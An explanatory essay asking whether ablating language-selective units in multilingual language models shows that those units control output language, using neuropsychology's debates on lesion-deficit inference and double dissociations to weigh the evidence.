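# Does ablating units selective for one language show that they control a model's output language?

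## What would it mean for a set of units to control the output language?

A multilingual language model is a neural network trained to continue text in many languages, so it can answer one person in Chinese and the next in French. In 2024, several research groups began searching these networks for units (single elements of the network's internal activity) that are active mainly on text in one language, and they found thousands. Switching off the units for one language usually harms the model's performance in that language more than in others, and some researchers have concluded that these units control which language the model writes.

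That conclusion rests on observations like one in *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024). Tang, Luo and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 2 70B, in Simplified Chinese, to imagine itself on the summit of Everest and describe its feelings and the view. The model answered in Simplified Chinese, as a proud and excited climber. They then set to zero the units that are active mainly on Simplified Chinese text and asked again. The new answer began with a sound Chinese sentence, but in Traditional characters, the older forms still used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. It repeated the thought in English, then returned to Chinese, with the Latin letters "my" and "ma" in place of two of the characters in the mountain's name.

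The units clearly matter, but this one sample answer is consistent with two very different accounts of what they do. They may have been keeping the model in Chinese, since English appeared once they were ablated, although the damaged model still started in Chinese and returned to it after the English sentence. Alternatively, the model may have lost many of its Simplified characters and produced whatever was next most probable in their place.

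### Units, selectivity and ablation

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the text so far into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for each vector and adds it to that vector. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. The program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The output language is a property of the resulting text, since the procedure has no setting for it. Researchers usually measure it by running a language identifier, a small classifier such as fastText, on the finished text.

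Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and the feed-forward block then works on each position separately. In its simplest form the block computes

$$h = \text{act}(\tilde{h} W_1)\, W_2$$

where $\tilde{h}$ is the vector coming in and act is a simple nonlinear function. A neuron is one column of $W_1$ followed by that function. It takes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers and produces a single number, its activation, which then scales a fixed vector, the matching row of $W_2$. So an active neuron pushes the running vector in a direction of its own, by an amount that depends on the text. Llama 2 70B has about 2.29 million such neurons.

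To find the ones that favour a language, Tang and colleagues fed the model 100 million tokens of Wikipedia in each of seven languages and counted how often each neuron's activation rose above zero. They rescaled each neuron's seven frequencies to sum to one and computed the entropy of the result:

$$\text{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \log p'_k$$

Here $p'_k$ is the rescaled frequency for language $k$, and LAPE stands for language activation probability entropy. A neuron active on 60% of Chinese tokens and 1% of the tokens in each of the other six languages would score about 0.47 (in natural logarithms), while a neuron equally active in all seven would score 1.95. Tang and colleagues selected the lowest-scoring 1% of neurons, excluding those rarely active in any language, which gave them about 5,000 for Chinese.

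A neuron counts as language-selective if its score is low, but the score measures only the neuron's activity, not its effect on the model. A neuron that responds to the Chinese full stop and influences nothing could score as low as one that much of the grammar depends on.

Ablation is meant to close this gap. The experimenter runs the model with the units fixed at an uninformative value, commonly zero, and compares the output with that of the untouched model. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) uses a gentler method, replacing the units' activity with a language-neutral average. The paper also uses the opposite intervention, activation, which sets the units to the level they normally have on text in a chosen language.

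*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) shows how much the results of observing and intervening can differ. In each layer of Qwen 3.5-2B, a small model from Alibaba, Srivastav found the direction that best separates activity on English text from activity on Chinese text. An observer could have identified the language from the activity in the early and middle layers as well as in the last. Srivastav then removed the activity along that direction, one layer at a time. Removing it in the early and middle layers had no effect, and Chinese characters still made up 89% of the answers to Chinese prompts. Removing it in the last layer cut their share to 17.6%.

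### Six claims

"The units control the language" can be a very weak claim, a very strong one, or something in between. The examples in the table use the Chinese-selective units.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Effect: the units make some difference to the output | Zeroing them changes the text no more than zeroing a random set of the same size |
| Necessity: without them the model fails to write Chinese, under the conditions of the test | The model still writes Chinese with the units off |
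| Specificity: losing them harms Chinese and largely spares other languages | The same ablation harms French or Spanish about as much |
| Sufficiency: setting them to their Chinese level brings Chinese about, given that the rest of the model is working | On a prompt that normally gets an English answer, the answer stays in English |
| Control: their setting determines which language comes out, while content and quality survive | Changing the setting leaves the language as it was, or changes it only by wrecking the answer |
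| Separate mechanism: they form a part of their own, whose work is to settle the language | They also supply Chinese words or grammar, or the language is settled just as well without them |

These claims are listed from least to most ambitious, but a later claim does not always imply the earlier ones. Units can be sufficient for Chinese without being necessary, if the model can also produce Chinese without them. They can be necessary for Chinese without being specific to it, if the model needs them to write in any language. To infer a separate mechanism, neuropsychologists have traditionally wanted a double dissociation, in which two lesions cause opposite patterns of loss. A single ablation cannot show this.

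Papers do not always label their evidence by the claim it supports. *CRANE* (2026), a method for finding language-specific neurons, tests for what it calls functional necessity by measuring whether masking a set of neurons hurts performance in the target language more than in others. In the table's terms, this is a test of specificity. A set of neurons could pass it even if the model still wrote in the target language after masking, only less well. The paper claims that its neurons are selective for one language, but not that they serve it exclusively.

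Some researchers use the stronger word "control". *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) describes its study of 21 languages as "identifying neurons that control language behavior". Its evidence goes beyond ablation, because the study also activates units for a target language. In one example, a German question gets a Japanese answer. Still, "language behavior" could mean which language the model writes or how well it handles that language. The paper also lists the fluency and quality of such forced answers as needing more rigorous evaluation, and control in the table's sense depends on both.

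The claim that a single neuron controls the output language looks weak. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports many language-specific neurons, spread through the model, but none that controls the output language by itself. A set of neurons might still control it jointly. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) casts doubt on that too, at least for a single localized module, because the neurons that mattered most for generation in its experiments were those whose activity held steady when the script or word order changed. Not finding a module is weak evidence that none exists, but it puts the burden of proof on those who say there is one.

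### Output language and competence

Competence in a language is how well a model predicts, understands or writes it, while the output language is the one the model writes in. A model can understand French well but respond in English, or respond in French but write it badly.

Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, compressed the weights of Cohere's 103-billion-parameter model Command R+ from 16 bits to 4. Human evaluators reported a 16.6% drop in quality for French. Yet the rate at which the model answered in the user's language, averaged over nine languages other than English, was 99.2% both before and after compression. For French alone, Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, measured 99.6% before and 99.9% after. Some of the drop in quality may reflect worse reasoning rather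 than worse French, since the evaluators judged whole answers. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) also found that compressing other models to 3 bits damaged French only modestly more than English. Still, the answers got worse while staying in French, which is enough to distinguish damage to a model's answers in a language from a change in its output language.

The opposite case comes from the work on language confusion, the tendency of models to answer in a language nobody asked for. There Marchisio and colleagues gave English prompts that asked for a reply in French to Command R Base, a smaller Cohere model without the usual training in following instructions. It replied in French 1.6% of the time. They then put five worked examples in front of each prompt, none of them with an answer in French, and the rate rose to 95.9%. Five examples in other languages do not teach a model French,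 and the weights were the same in both tests. The French had been there all along. (The language identifier does not grade style, so the figures say nothing about how good it was.)

Common measures can fail to separate control of the output language from competence in it. Perplexity, the usual measure in ablation studies, reflects how badly a model predicts existing text. A rise on Chinese text shows a loss of competence in Chinese, but not which language the model would use when generating its own text. *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025) uses a score that combines competence and language choice. After switching units off, it counts an answer as accurate only if both the number and the language are right. When that score falls, the model may be getting its sums wrong in Chinese or getting them right in English.

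### Selector and store

A model that writes Chinese needs a store, meaning whatever holds the words and grammar of Chinese. It may also have a selector, a component whose state determines whether the output is in Chinese. Ablating part of the store could change the output language even if that part doesn't select it, just as removing the black cartridge from a colour printer makes text print in a mixture of the other inks even though the cartridge doesn't choose the colour.

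Ablating a selector while leaving the stores intact should produce fluent text in another language, whereas ablating a store should produce attempts at Chinese with errors in individual parts. The Everest answer shows some of both. Other ablations have given clearer examples. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) switched off 1,000 neurons at a time in Llama 3 8B. Ablating one group produced gibberish, while ablating another occasionally produced a coherent answer in the wrong language, such as English instead of Italian.

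Even a clean switch of language does not prove that the ablation removed a selector, because damage to the store can also cause a switch through the softmax. The probabilities must sum to one, so lowering the scores of Chinese tokens raises the probability of all the others. Suppose that only two tokens are plausible, a Chinese one with a score of 5 and an English one with a score of 4. The Chinese token then has a probability of 73%. If damage to the store lowers its score by 2 points, its probability falls to 27%, and the model will usually produce the English token. The text so far then contains English, which makes more English likely.

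Selection can also fail when the store is intact. *Language Confusion Gate* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined cases where Qwen3-8B, while translating, had a token from a wrong language among its candidates for the next position. The wrong-language token was the most probable one 56.74% of the time. A token in the right language was among the top three in 99.29% of cases, so the right words were almost always available even when they weren't ranked first. Part of the cause was in the final scoring step, where tokens from widely used languages tend to have longer output vectors, which magnify their scores. This bias can change the output language, but it would be hard to call it a selector or a store.

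Evidence for something more like a selector has to show the output language changing while the store stays untouched. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues came close with single words in *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024). They gave Llama 2 7B two prompts, one asking it to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, the other to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. At one layer, they copied the running vector at the last position of the first prompt into the same place in the second. When they copied at any of the first twelve layers, the model still tended to produce the Chinese word for lemon. When they copied at late layers, it produced "libro", Italian for book. In between, at roughly layers 12 to 16, it produced "limone", Italian for lemon. At those layers the copied vector carried over the language but not yet the concept, and the unaltered later layers supplied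 the Italian word. But the experiment moved the entire running vector at one position, so it shows that a signal for the output language exists there without tying that signal to any particular set of units.

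## What can be inferred when damage removes one ability and spares another?

Ablating units to see what goes wrong is a new version of an old method called lesion-deficit inference. Nineteenth-century neurologists compared the location of a patient's injury (the lesion) with the loss of ability that followed (the deficit), and concluded that the injured part had served that ability. From the 1960s, cognitive neuropsychologists used the abilities that patients lost and kept as evidence about what parts the normal mind has. They argued at length about when the inference works, and much of that argument also applies to a language model with some of its units switched off.

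*Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) describes an early success of this kind of inference. After surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes, a patient known as HM could no longer commit new events to long-term memory, but he could still repeat six digits he had just heard. The standard theory of the time explained this easily. It held that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory, so long-term memory needs everything short-term memory needs plus something more, and HM had lost only that additional part. Another patient, KF, had suffered a severe head injury. Given two digits, he could recall only the first, yet he learned new material normally. This was impossible under the standard theory, as the psychologist Tim Shallice remarked when he first heard of the case, and opinion moved towards theories with a second route into long-term memory.

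### What the inference assumes

In 1986 the neuropsychologist Alfonso Caramazza set out what has to be true of minds and brains for this kind of reasoning to work. Fischer-Baum and Campana, in *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology* (2017), list four assumptions:

- The mind consists of separable parts.
- Local brain damage can impair one part and leave the others intact.
- Everyone's mind has roughly the same parts.
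- Damage takes something away without building anything new, so a patient's mind is a normal mind with pieces missing.

The last of these is called subtractivity or transparency. In *Cognitive Neuropsychology and Computational Modelling*, Humphreys, Heinke and Yoon use "transparency" for a slightly different idea, that the symptoms reveal which part is missing or which surviving part is producing the behaviour.

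Fischer-Baum and Campana think that brain changes after an injury threaten subtractivity less than they seem to. For example, after damage to a reading area on the left side of the brain, scans often show more activity on the right when the patient reads. This activity may come from a weaker reading pathway that existed before the injury. If so, the patient is using an existing pathway more, which subtractivity allows.

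Some of these assumptions are easier to meet in a language model. The experimenter runs the same model with and without the units, so nobody has to assume that two different minds share a design. The experimenter also chooses which units to remove, whereas a stroke damages whatever the blocked artery supplied. The weights stay fixed while the damaged model runs, so it cannot relearn anything, although later layers may partly compensate for the loss. Assuming separable parts is much less safe, because the dispute is about whether each language has its own parts.

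The symptoms can also mislead when the parts really are separate. Patients with visual apraxia recognise an object they see but cannot show how to use it, though they can if they are given its name. Suppose there are two routes from seeing an object to acting on it, one direct and one through knowledge of what the object is. If the injury had only removed the direct route, the intact route through knowledge should have been enough. Humphreys and colleagues built a computer model with both routes and damaged the direct one. The damaged route sent noise to the stage where actions were selected, disrupting the correct signal from the other route. When the input was a name, the direct route was inactive and the model produced the right action.

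Farah, in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, questioned the same assumption, that the undamaged parts go on working as before. This matters for ablation because fixing a unit at zero can do more than remove its signal. If later layers normally receive some other value from that unit, the zero may itself be a misleading input.

### Why a single dissociation is weak

Even if all the assumptions hold, a single lesion that impairs one ability and spares another shows little by itself. KF's case was informative because the leading theory had ruled it out. Usually a more mundane explanation is available. Shallice gave the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are harder, so nobody would conclude from this that the brain has separate systems for common and rare words. He called this kind of result a resource artefact.

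Suppose tasks A and B depend on one shared system, and A needs 40% of its capacity while B needs 80%. A patient left with 90% after damage can do both tasks, and a patient left with 30% can do neither. A patient left with 60% can do A but not B, and an observer who sees only the results might think the injury had hit a separate system used only for B. Chater and Ganis, in *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes* (1991), compare this to walking and running. Many people can walk normally but hardly run, even though both use the same legs.

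A language with little training data could be in the position of task B. A model that learned English from an enormous amount of text and Swahili from very little might need 80% of some shared set of units to write passable Swihili, but only 40% to write passable English. Ablating enough of these units would then ruin its Swahili and spare its English, even if none of them were specific to Swahili. Experiments would have to show whether a given model's Swahili is fragile in this way, but a study that ablates its "Swahili units" and finds that Swahili suffers most has not yet ruled it out.

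Ablating a random set of units of the same size is a partial check. If Swahili also fails first under random damage, we learn little about the chosen units from the original result. If random damage has no effect, the chosen units may still just be more influential than average. Every language could depend on them, with Swahili the first to fail when they are removed.

### How a second lesion helps

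The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed a better test in 1955. He was considering damage to the temporal lobes that made it harder to tell things apart by sight but not by touch. As Davies explains, Teuber saw that sight might be more vulnerable to this damage than touch. He therefore asked for a second lesion, in a different place, that impaired touch and spared sight. He called the combined pattern a double dissociation.

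The second lesion, which impairs task A and spares task B, rules out the simple resource artefact. In the example above, any damage to the shared system that stops the patient doing A leaves less than 40% of its capacity, which is also too little for B. Similarly, if ablating one set of units ruins English and leaves Swahili intact, Swahili's fragility cannot explain the result.

But a double dissociation doesn't require two separate systems. Chater's *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* challenges the inference with a case in which two tasks share almost all their machinery and each has a small part of its own. The tasks might even share everything. Suppose two parts, M1 and M2, both serve both tasks. Task A needs 80% of M1 and 40% of M2, while task B needs 40% of M1 and 80% of M2. Damage that leaves 60% of M1 impairs only A, and damage that leaves 60% of M2 impairs only B.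 Together, these two resource artefacts form a double dissociation.

In a language model, Chinese might depend more than French on units that handle characters split across several tokens, and French might depend more on units that make word endings agree. Ablating the first kind would mainly harm Chinese, and ablating the second would mainly harm French, even though both kinds might also be used for Japanese, German and many other languages. A researcher could then mistake them for units dedicated to Chinese and French.

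Even when two abilities can be lost separately, they may not depend on distinct parts. Shallice pointed out that two patients with blind spots in different places show a double dissociation, since each can see where the other cannot. Yet the cells that deal with neighbouring places in the visual field all do the same job. Chater and Ganis give an everyday example. A blister in one place on the hand can stop someone throwing a javelin but not climbing a rope, and a blister slightly further along can do the reverse, though both activities use the same hand. Researchers later produced double dissociations by damaging artificial networks that had no separate system for each task.

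### Comparing languages and comparing lesions

Whether a set of results counts as a double dissociation depends on whether the researcher compares two tasks after the same lesion or two lesions on the same task.

Comparing tasks after the same lesion is the more natural choice, but it does not rule out a single shared system. Suppose two tasks depend on one system, and as damage increases, performance on task A holds up well until the damage is severe and then collapses, while performance on task B declines steadily. With 70% of the system's capacity left, a patient might score 95 on A and 70 on B. With 20% left, another patient might score 5 on A and 20 on B. The severely injured patient is worse at both tasks, and damage to one system explains all four scores. The pattern still looks like a double dissociation, because the mildly injured patient is better at A than B and the severely injured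 patient is better at B than A.

Statistical tests do not remove the problem. Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray, in *Wanted* (2003), proposed that a dissociation should require a significant difference between a patient's scores on the two tasks. This rules out calling it a dissociation when two scores merely fall just either side of a cut-off, but both differences in the example could be significant.

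The comparison between tasks also depends on the scale. The invented figures below are perplexities, so higher is worse.

| | Chinese text | French text |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged model | 8 | 20 |
| Chinese-selective units off | 16 | 30 |
| French-selective units off | 12 | 40 |

Whether turning off the Chinese-selective units seems to affect Chinese or French more depends on how the rise in perplexity is measured. Chinese has the larger proportional rise, since its perplexity doubles while that of French rises by half. But French has the larger rise in points, 10 compared with 8 for Chinese. Neither scale is the correct one. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, and a tokenizer may cut Chinese and French text into pieces of very different lengths, so a point of perplexity need not mean the same thing in the two languages.

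Comparing the two ablations within a column, on the same language, avoids this difficulty. Ablating the Chinese-selective units harms Chinese more than ablating the French-selective units does (16 against 12), and harms French less (30 against 40). Taking logarithms, squaring the figures or converting them to percentages of the undamaged score would change the size of these differences but not their order. Davies, following Shallice, regards this comparison between lesions as the crucial one. Neuropsychologists have often required instead that each patient perform normally on the spared task, but Davies points out that patients can meet that requirement even when the difference between them is too small to count.

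The reason it excludes a single shared capacity takes two lines. Write $p$ for the capacity that a lesion leaves, and let the scores on the two tasks be $g_1(p)$ and $g_2(p)$, where a higher score is better and neither score ever falls as capacity rises. If lesion 1 leaves at least as much capacity as lesion 2, then

$$p_1 \ge p_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g_1(p_1) \ge g_1(p_2) \ \text{ and } \ g_2(p_1) \ge g_2(p_2)$$

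So the patient with lesion 1 does at least as well on both tasks. If each patient does better than the other on a different task, a single capacity cannot account for the results.

### What a crossed pattern excludes

That argument assumes that more capacity never hurts either task. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, warned that a single process can mimic even a double dissociation. Kadlec and van Rooij (2003), in *Beyond Existence*, work out when a single process can be excluded by a crossed pattern, in which one lesion is worse for the first task and the other lesion is worse for the second. The pattern excludes a single process if both tasks improve as the process becomes more efficient, but not if the process might help one task and hurt the other.

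A single mechanism could plausibly produce a double dissociation between languages, because their tokens compete for probability in the softmax. Suppose a model has one internal quantity that favours Chinese when it is high and French when it is low. Ablating one set of units lowers it and harms Chinese, while ablating another set raises it and harms French. The researcher sees a double dissociation, even though the model has only one mechanism for choosing between the languages.

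To exclude a single process of this kind as well, Dunn and Kirsner proposed looking for a reversed association, in which the scores on two tasks rise or fall together in one comparison and move in opposite directions in another. The table contains one. Removing the Chinese-selective units from the undamaged model makes both languages worse, but between the two damaged models, Chinese improves as French gets worse. No single quantity can produce both results if each score only moves one way as that quantity rises.

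A cleaner double dissociation would rule out fewer explanations. Suppose that the first ablation had left French at exactly 20 and the second had left Chinese at exactly 8, the textbook pattern in which each ablation damages one language and leaves the other untouched. A single quantity could then account for all three rows, provided that each language stops improving once the quantity favours it enough. The quantity would be low in the first damaged model, intermediate in the undamaged one and high in the second damaged model. The table excludes a single process because each ablation also mildly harmed the other language, which an author might apologise for as imperfect specificity.

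Even a reversed association does not show that Chinese and French have separate stores. Teuber suggested that a large brain lesion may have both a specific effect, which depends on its location, and a general effect, which depends on its size. Similarly, switching off any large set of units may degrade the model in general, while the choice of units also shifts the balance between Chinese and French. These two processes could together produce the figures in the table, even though neither is a store of Chinese.

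Kadlec and van Rooij show that a reversed association can appear even when the two processes aren't independent, contrary to Dunn and Kirsner's claim. In their counterexample, a task's score is the sum of two processes, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $p_2$ always equals $-p_1^2$. The score is then $p_1 - p_1^2$, which rises until $p_1$ reaches 0.5 and then falls. So under the stated assumptions, a reversed association can show that one process isn't enough, but it doesn't show that two processes vary independently.

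### Proof or best explanation

Much of the dispute over double dissociations is about how strong the inference was meant to be. Teuber wrote that a double dissociation was "what is needed for conclusive proof", and critics took neuropsychologists to be claiming roughly that. Once the critics had built systems that showed double dissociations without separate modules, they could say that the method rested on a mistake, and one paper was titled "Why double dissociations don't mean much".

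Davies thinks that the critics have refuted a rule hardly anyone used. No evidence in psychology logically entails a theory that explains it, and he notes that nobody writes papers called "Reaction times don't mean much". In his view, neuropsychologists reason from a double dissociation as other scientists reason from their data, by inference to the best explanation. They list the explanations that could account for the pattern and favour the one that does so best, taking into account everything else they know. (Shallice himself complained that some had treated the inference "illicitly" as though it were almost a matter of logic, so the rule may have had a few more followers than Davies allows.)

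He puts the point in terms of probability. Let $T_1$ be the theory that one system serves both tasks, $T_2$ the theory that there are two, and $DD$ the observed double dissociation. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{\Pr(T_2 \mid DD)}{\Pr(T_1 \mid DD)} = \frac{\Pr(DD \mid T_2)}{\Pr(DD \mid T_1)} \times \frac{\Pr(T_2)}{\Pr(T_1)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how far the evidence shifts the odds. Davies illustrates it with an imaginary brain that has only two locations. If one system spread over the whole brain serves both tasks, he supposes that two injured patients show a double dissociation one time in a thousand. If there are two systems, he gives even odds that they too are spread out, in which case the figure is again one in a thousand, or that each has its own location. With separate locations, a double dissociation appears one time in ten when the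 patients' injuries are in different places and never when they are in the same place. If nobody knows where the injuries are and both arrangements are equally probable, the probability under the two-system theory is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.001) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}(0.1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0)\right) = 0.0255$$

The likelihood ratio is therefore 25.5. If a scan then shows that the injuries are in different places, the ratio rises to 50.5. Someone who initially thought the two-system theory was a hundred times less probable than its rival would still think it only about half as probable as its rival after both findings.

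The figures are made up, and the argument depends on them. Chater and Ganis concluded from damaging a simple electronic circuit that a double dissociation "implies little about the structure of the underlying system". In Davies's terms, this means that the likelihood ratio is often close to one. In *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology* (1994), Glymour asked more generally how far such data could settle the mind's architecture even if the usual assumptions were true. Davies replies that the data need only shift the balance between theories. That seems right as an account of the logic, but it means that the strength of the evidence from a double dissociation depends on how often the rival explanations would have produced the same pattern. Researchers can't find that out by repeating the injury in human patients.

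With a language model, a researcher can ablate thousands of random sets of units and count how often a double dissociation between Chinese and French appears. Sets matched for activity and layer would be a closer comparison than random sets for units picked because they were active on Chinese.

If the crossing appears in the comparison between lesions, a double dissociation between Chinese and French proves that the two languages do not draw on a single capacity that helps them both. It does not prove that each language has its own module, as the shared parts M1 and M2 show. Treated as evidence for the best explanation, the same result can make it considerably more probable that Chinese and French depend on partly different units. It is very weak evidence about whether those units select the language, because losing part of a store could produce the same pattern as losing a selector.

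## Can a double dissociation appear without separate modules?

Artificial networks can show whether a system without separate modules can produce double dissociations, because their builders know what modules the networks contain. Several psychologists have trained small networks, damaged them and looked for double dissociations, but they disagree about what the results mean.

### Two patients and one network

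In the best-known case, two patients had lost much of their ability to read. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* reports that PW could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones, while CAV could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones. Each patient did better than the other on one kind of word, so a single capacity that helps with both kinds cannot explain the two patients. Separate stores in the brain for concrete and abstract words would explain this pattern, but they may not be the only explanation.

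Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, built a network that could produce both deficits without any such stores. It read 40 words aloud by way of their meanings. Each concrete word was paired with an abstract word that differed by one letter, such as "tart" and "tact" or "rope" and "role". Letter units fed ten intermediate units, which fed 98 meaning units, each standing for a feature such as being found in woods or having a duration. Concrete words had an average of 18.2 of these features, compared with 4.7 for abstract words. The meaning units drove a second network that produced the sounds.

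The meaning units also exchanged signals with ten "clean-up" units. The letters first produced a rough version of a word's meaning, and over several cycles this loop pushed it towards the exact one.

Plaut and Shallice removed connections at random from one place at a time, and repeated each lesion fifty times. The averages for two of the lesions show the crossed pattern:

| Connections removed | Concrete words correct | Abstract words correct |
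|---|---|---|
| 20% of those from letters to intermediate units | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| 70% of those from meaning units to clean-up units | 28.4% | 42.7% |

They attribute the difference to the number of features in a word's meaning. A concrete word has many, so it engages the clean-up loop strongly, and the loop can correct errors in the meaning computed from the letters. An abstract word gets little help from the loop and depends more on an accurate signal from the letters. In the undamaged network, concrete words drove most clean-up units close to fully on or fully off, while abstract words left them nearer the middle. Moderate damage to the loop produced no reliable difference between the two kinds of word, and abstract words had an advantage only when the damage was severe.

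Both kinds of word use both sets of connections, so this network is an example of the case in the previous section, where two tasks share two parts but depend on them to different degrees. Plaut returned to the network in *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995) and argued that it had no separable components of the kind a modular theorist would infer. He also compared individual lesions of the same size, and their effects varied enough to make him doubt conclusions drawn from single patients.

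Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) explain in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* why it matters that results varied between damaged versions of Plaut's network. Damage on the letter side mostly hurt abstract words, and damage to the clean-up side mostly hurt concrete ones, but random damage at either site could produce either deficit, depending partly on which connections were lost. A researcher who saw only one damaged network from each site could have matched the sites to the deficits the wrong way round.

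Malharin and colleagues tried to reproduce this in a simpler network, where letter units connected directly to meaning units and the meaning units connected to one another. They trained ten networks, copied each ten times and removed between 10% and 80% of one of these two sets of connections. When they damaged the connections from letters to meanings, most of the hundred copies did worse on abstract words than on concrete ones, but at every level of damage some showed the reverse. Damage to the connections among the meaning units hurt concrete words more in all but a few borderline cases, so only damage to the letter-to-meaning connections produced both deficits.

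Their criterion for the unusual deficit was lenient. A damaged copy of the network counted if the meanings it produced were further from the correct ones for concrete words than for abstract words, even slightly. Among a hundred damaged copies, a few should meet this criterion by chance. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with a single mechanism in which apparent double dissociations are just the two tails of a bell curve.

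### What happens in larger networks

The best reply to Plaut is John Bullinaria and Nick Chater's 1995 argument that damage to small networks can produce convincing double dissociations by chance, but damage to larger ones produces only a single dissociation.

They trained networks on some items that follow a general rule and others that are exceptions, as a child learns to read "tint" by rule and "pint" as an exception. Training on "dint" makes a network better at "tint", because the two words require similar changes to the weights, whereas training on "pint" makes it worse. So the network learns regular items faster. An output unit adds up the signals reaching it and gives a clear answer only if the total is far enough above or below zero, and regular items end up with totals further past that threshold. Damage tends to shrink the totals towards zero, so the items closest to the threshold,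 usually the exceptions, fail first. Bullinaria reports much the same pattern whether one removes units, removes connections, scales down the weights or adds noise to them.

In a small network, one unit can upset this order. Write $x_j$ for the activity of unit $j$ and $w_{ij}$ for its connection to output $i$. Its share of the output's total is

$$C = \frac{w_{ij}\,x_j}{\sum_k w_{ik}\,x_k}$$

If $C$ is greater than 1, the unit contributes more than the total, and the other units' combined contribution has the opposite sign. Removing that unit reverses the answer, and it is largely chance whether this affects a regular item or an exception. In Bullinaria's simulations, many contributions exceeded the total in a network with 30 hidden units (the units between input and output), but very few did with 100. He thinks a network may need tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as its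 task strictly requires before these chance effects stop.

This is a good explanation of the spread among Plaut's individual lesions, since his network had only ten intermediate units and ten clean-up units. It also fits Malharin and colleagues' network, where words had at most four letters and losing the connections from one letter could have a large effect.

But the reply does not refute Plaut's averages. On average over fifty random lesions, damage at one site hurt abstract words more, and severe damage at the other hurt concrete words more. The accidents of a small network do not explain this result, and Bullinaria accepts it. He says that the two sites contribute to the two kinds of word to different degrees, and that the remaining disagreement is about whether to call them modules, a word he would rather people stopped using.

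If large networks without modules always lose exceptions first, a patient who shows the opposite loss is informative. Bullinaria describes a patient, WB, who could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones, which can be read only by rule. Chater notes that this single dissociation challenges some network models of reading. It helps distinguish between theories more than a double dissociation would in a network that is too small.

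Bullinaria later found a counterexample to the 1995 conclusion. Frequent items are also robust, so an exception that appears often enough in training can withstand damage better than a regular item that appears rarely. He trained a network with 100 hidden units on 200 regular items and 20 exceptions, and varied how much more often the exceptions appeared. At a ratio of about 30 to 1, light damage mostly impaired performance on the regular items, while heavy damage mostly impaired performance on the exceptions. He could produce a crossed double dissociation in a fully distributed network by comparing different amounts of two kinds of damage, removing units and removing connections.

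He found this only by balancing the two influences carefully, and he asks whether such a balance is too unnatural to matter. It may not be for languages. A model could perform well in Chinese because it was trained on a lot of Chinese, and in Catalan because Catalan resembles Spanish. Different kinds of damage could weaken these two sources of robustness at different rates. Experiments would have to show whether, in an actual model, one kind of damage harms Chinese more and another harms Catalan more.

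### Do dissociations follow the local structure?

A double dissociation may reflect something real about the damaged units. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, tested this by looking inside their networks before damaging them. One task, taken from Bullinaria and Chater, was to copy eight binary digits, but to flip the last three if the first four were all 0 or all 1. They trained 20 networks with 16 hidden units each and switched off one unit at a time. On average, about five of the 16 lesions left a network better at plain copying than at the flipped patterns, and about four did the reverse.

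In the network that Medler and colleagues describe in detail, most units responded to a single digit of the input, and removing one of these tended to impair plain copying. Three units responded to the patterns that required flipping, and removing any of them impaired performance on those patterns. Three more had no structure that the researchers could interpret, and removing them had little effect. So the dissociations did follow differences between units.

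However, the errors caused by switching off a unit do not always match what the unit is tuned to. A second group of networks, each with nine hidden units, judged logical arguments. In one of these networks, switching off a certain unit caused 192 errors on "if … then" arguments and none on "not both" arguments. An experimenter would have labelled it an "if … then" unit, but its activity showed that it was tuned to both types of argument. Medler and colleagues conclude that a double dissociation requires some "functional localization", meaning that units specialise to some extent. This is a much weaker condition than having a separate module for each ability.

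### What changes when the units are chosen

Bullinaria and Chater's reply concerns random damage. A large random set contains roughly the same mixture of units as the whole network, so the effects of damaging it average out. Researchers who ablate language-selective units choose units whose activity differs between languages, and that difference does not average out however large the network is.

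Suppose each unit in a network supports languages A and B by separate amounts between 0 and 1. The two amounts are independent and uniformly distributed, and a language's total support is the sum of its support across all units. This network has no modules. Its units do not even fall into groups, because every combination of the two amounts is equally common.

Now remove every unit whose support for A, written $a$, exceeds its support for B by more than 0.5. For a given $a$ above 0.5, these are the units whose support for B lies between 0 and $a - 0.5$. They make up an eighth of the network, and the support lost, per unit of the original network, is

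$$\text{A: } \int_{0.5}^{1} a\,(a-0.5)\,da \approx 0.104 \qquad\quad \text{B: } \int_{0.5}^{1} \tfrac{1}{2}(a-0.5)^2\,da \approx 0.021$$

Before the lesion, each language had an average support of 0.5 per unit, so A loses 20.8% of its support and B only 4.2%. Removing the units that favour B by more than 0.5 reverses these losses. Together, the two lesions produce a double dissociation. A loses more from the first lesion and B more from the second, and Davies regards this comparison between lesions as crucial.

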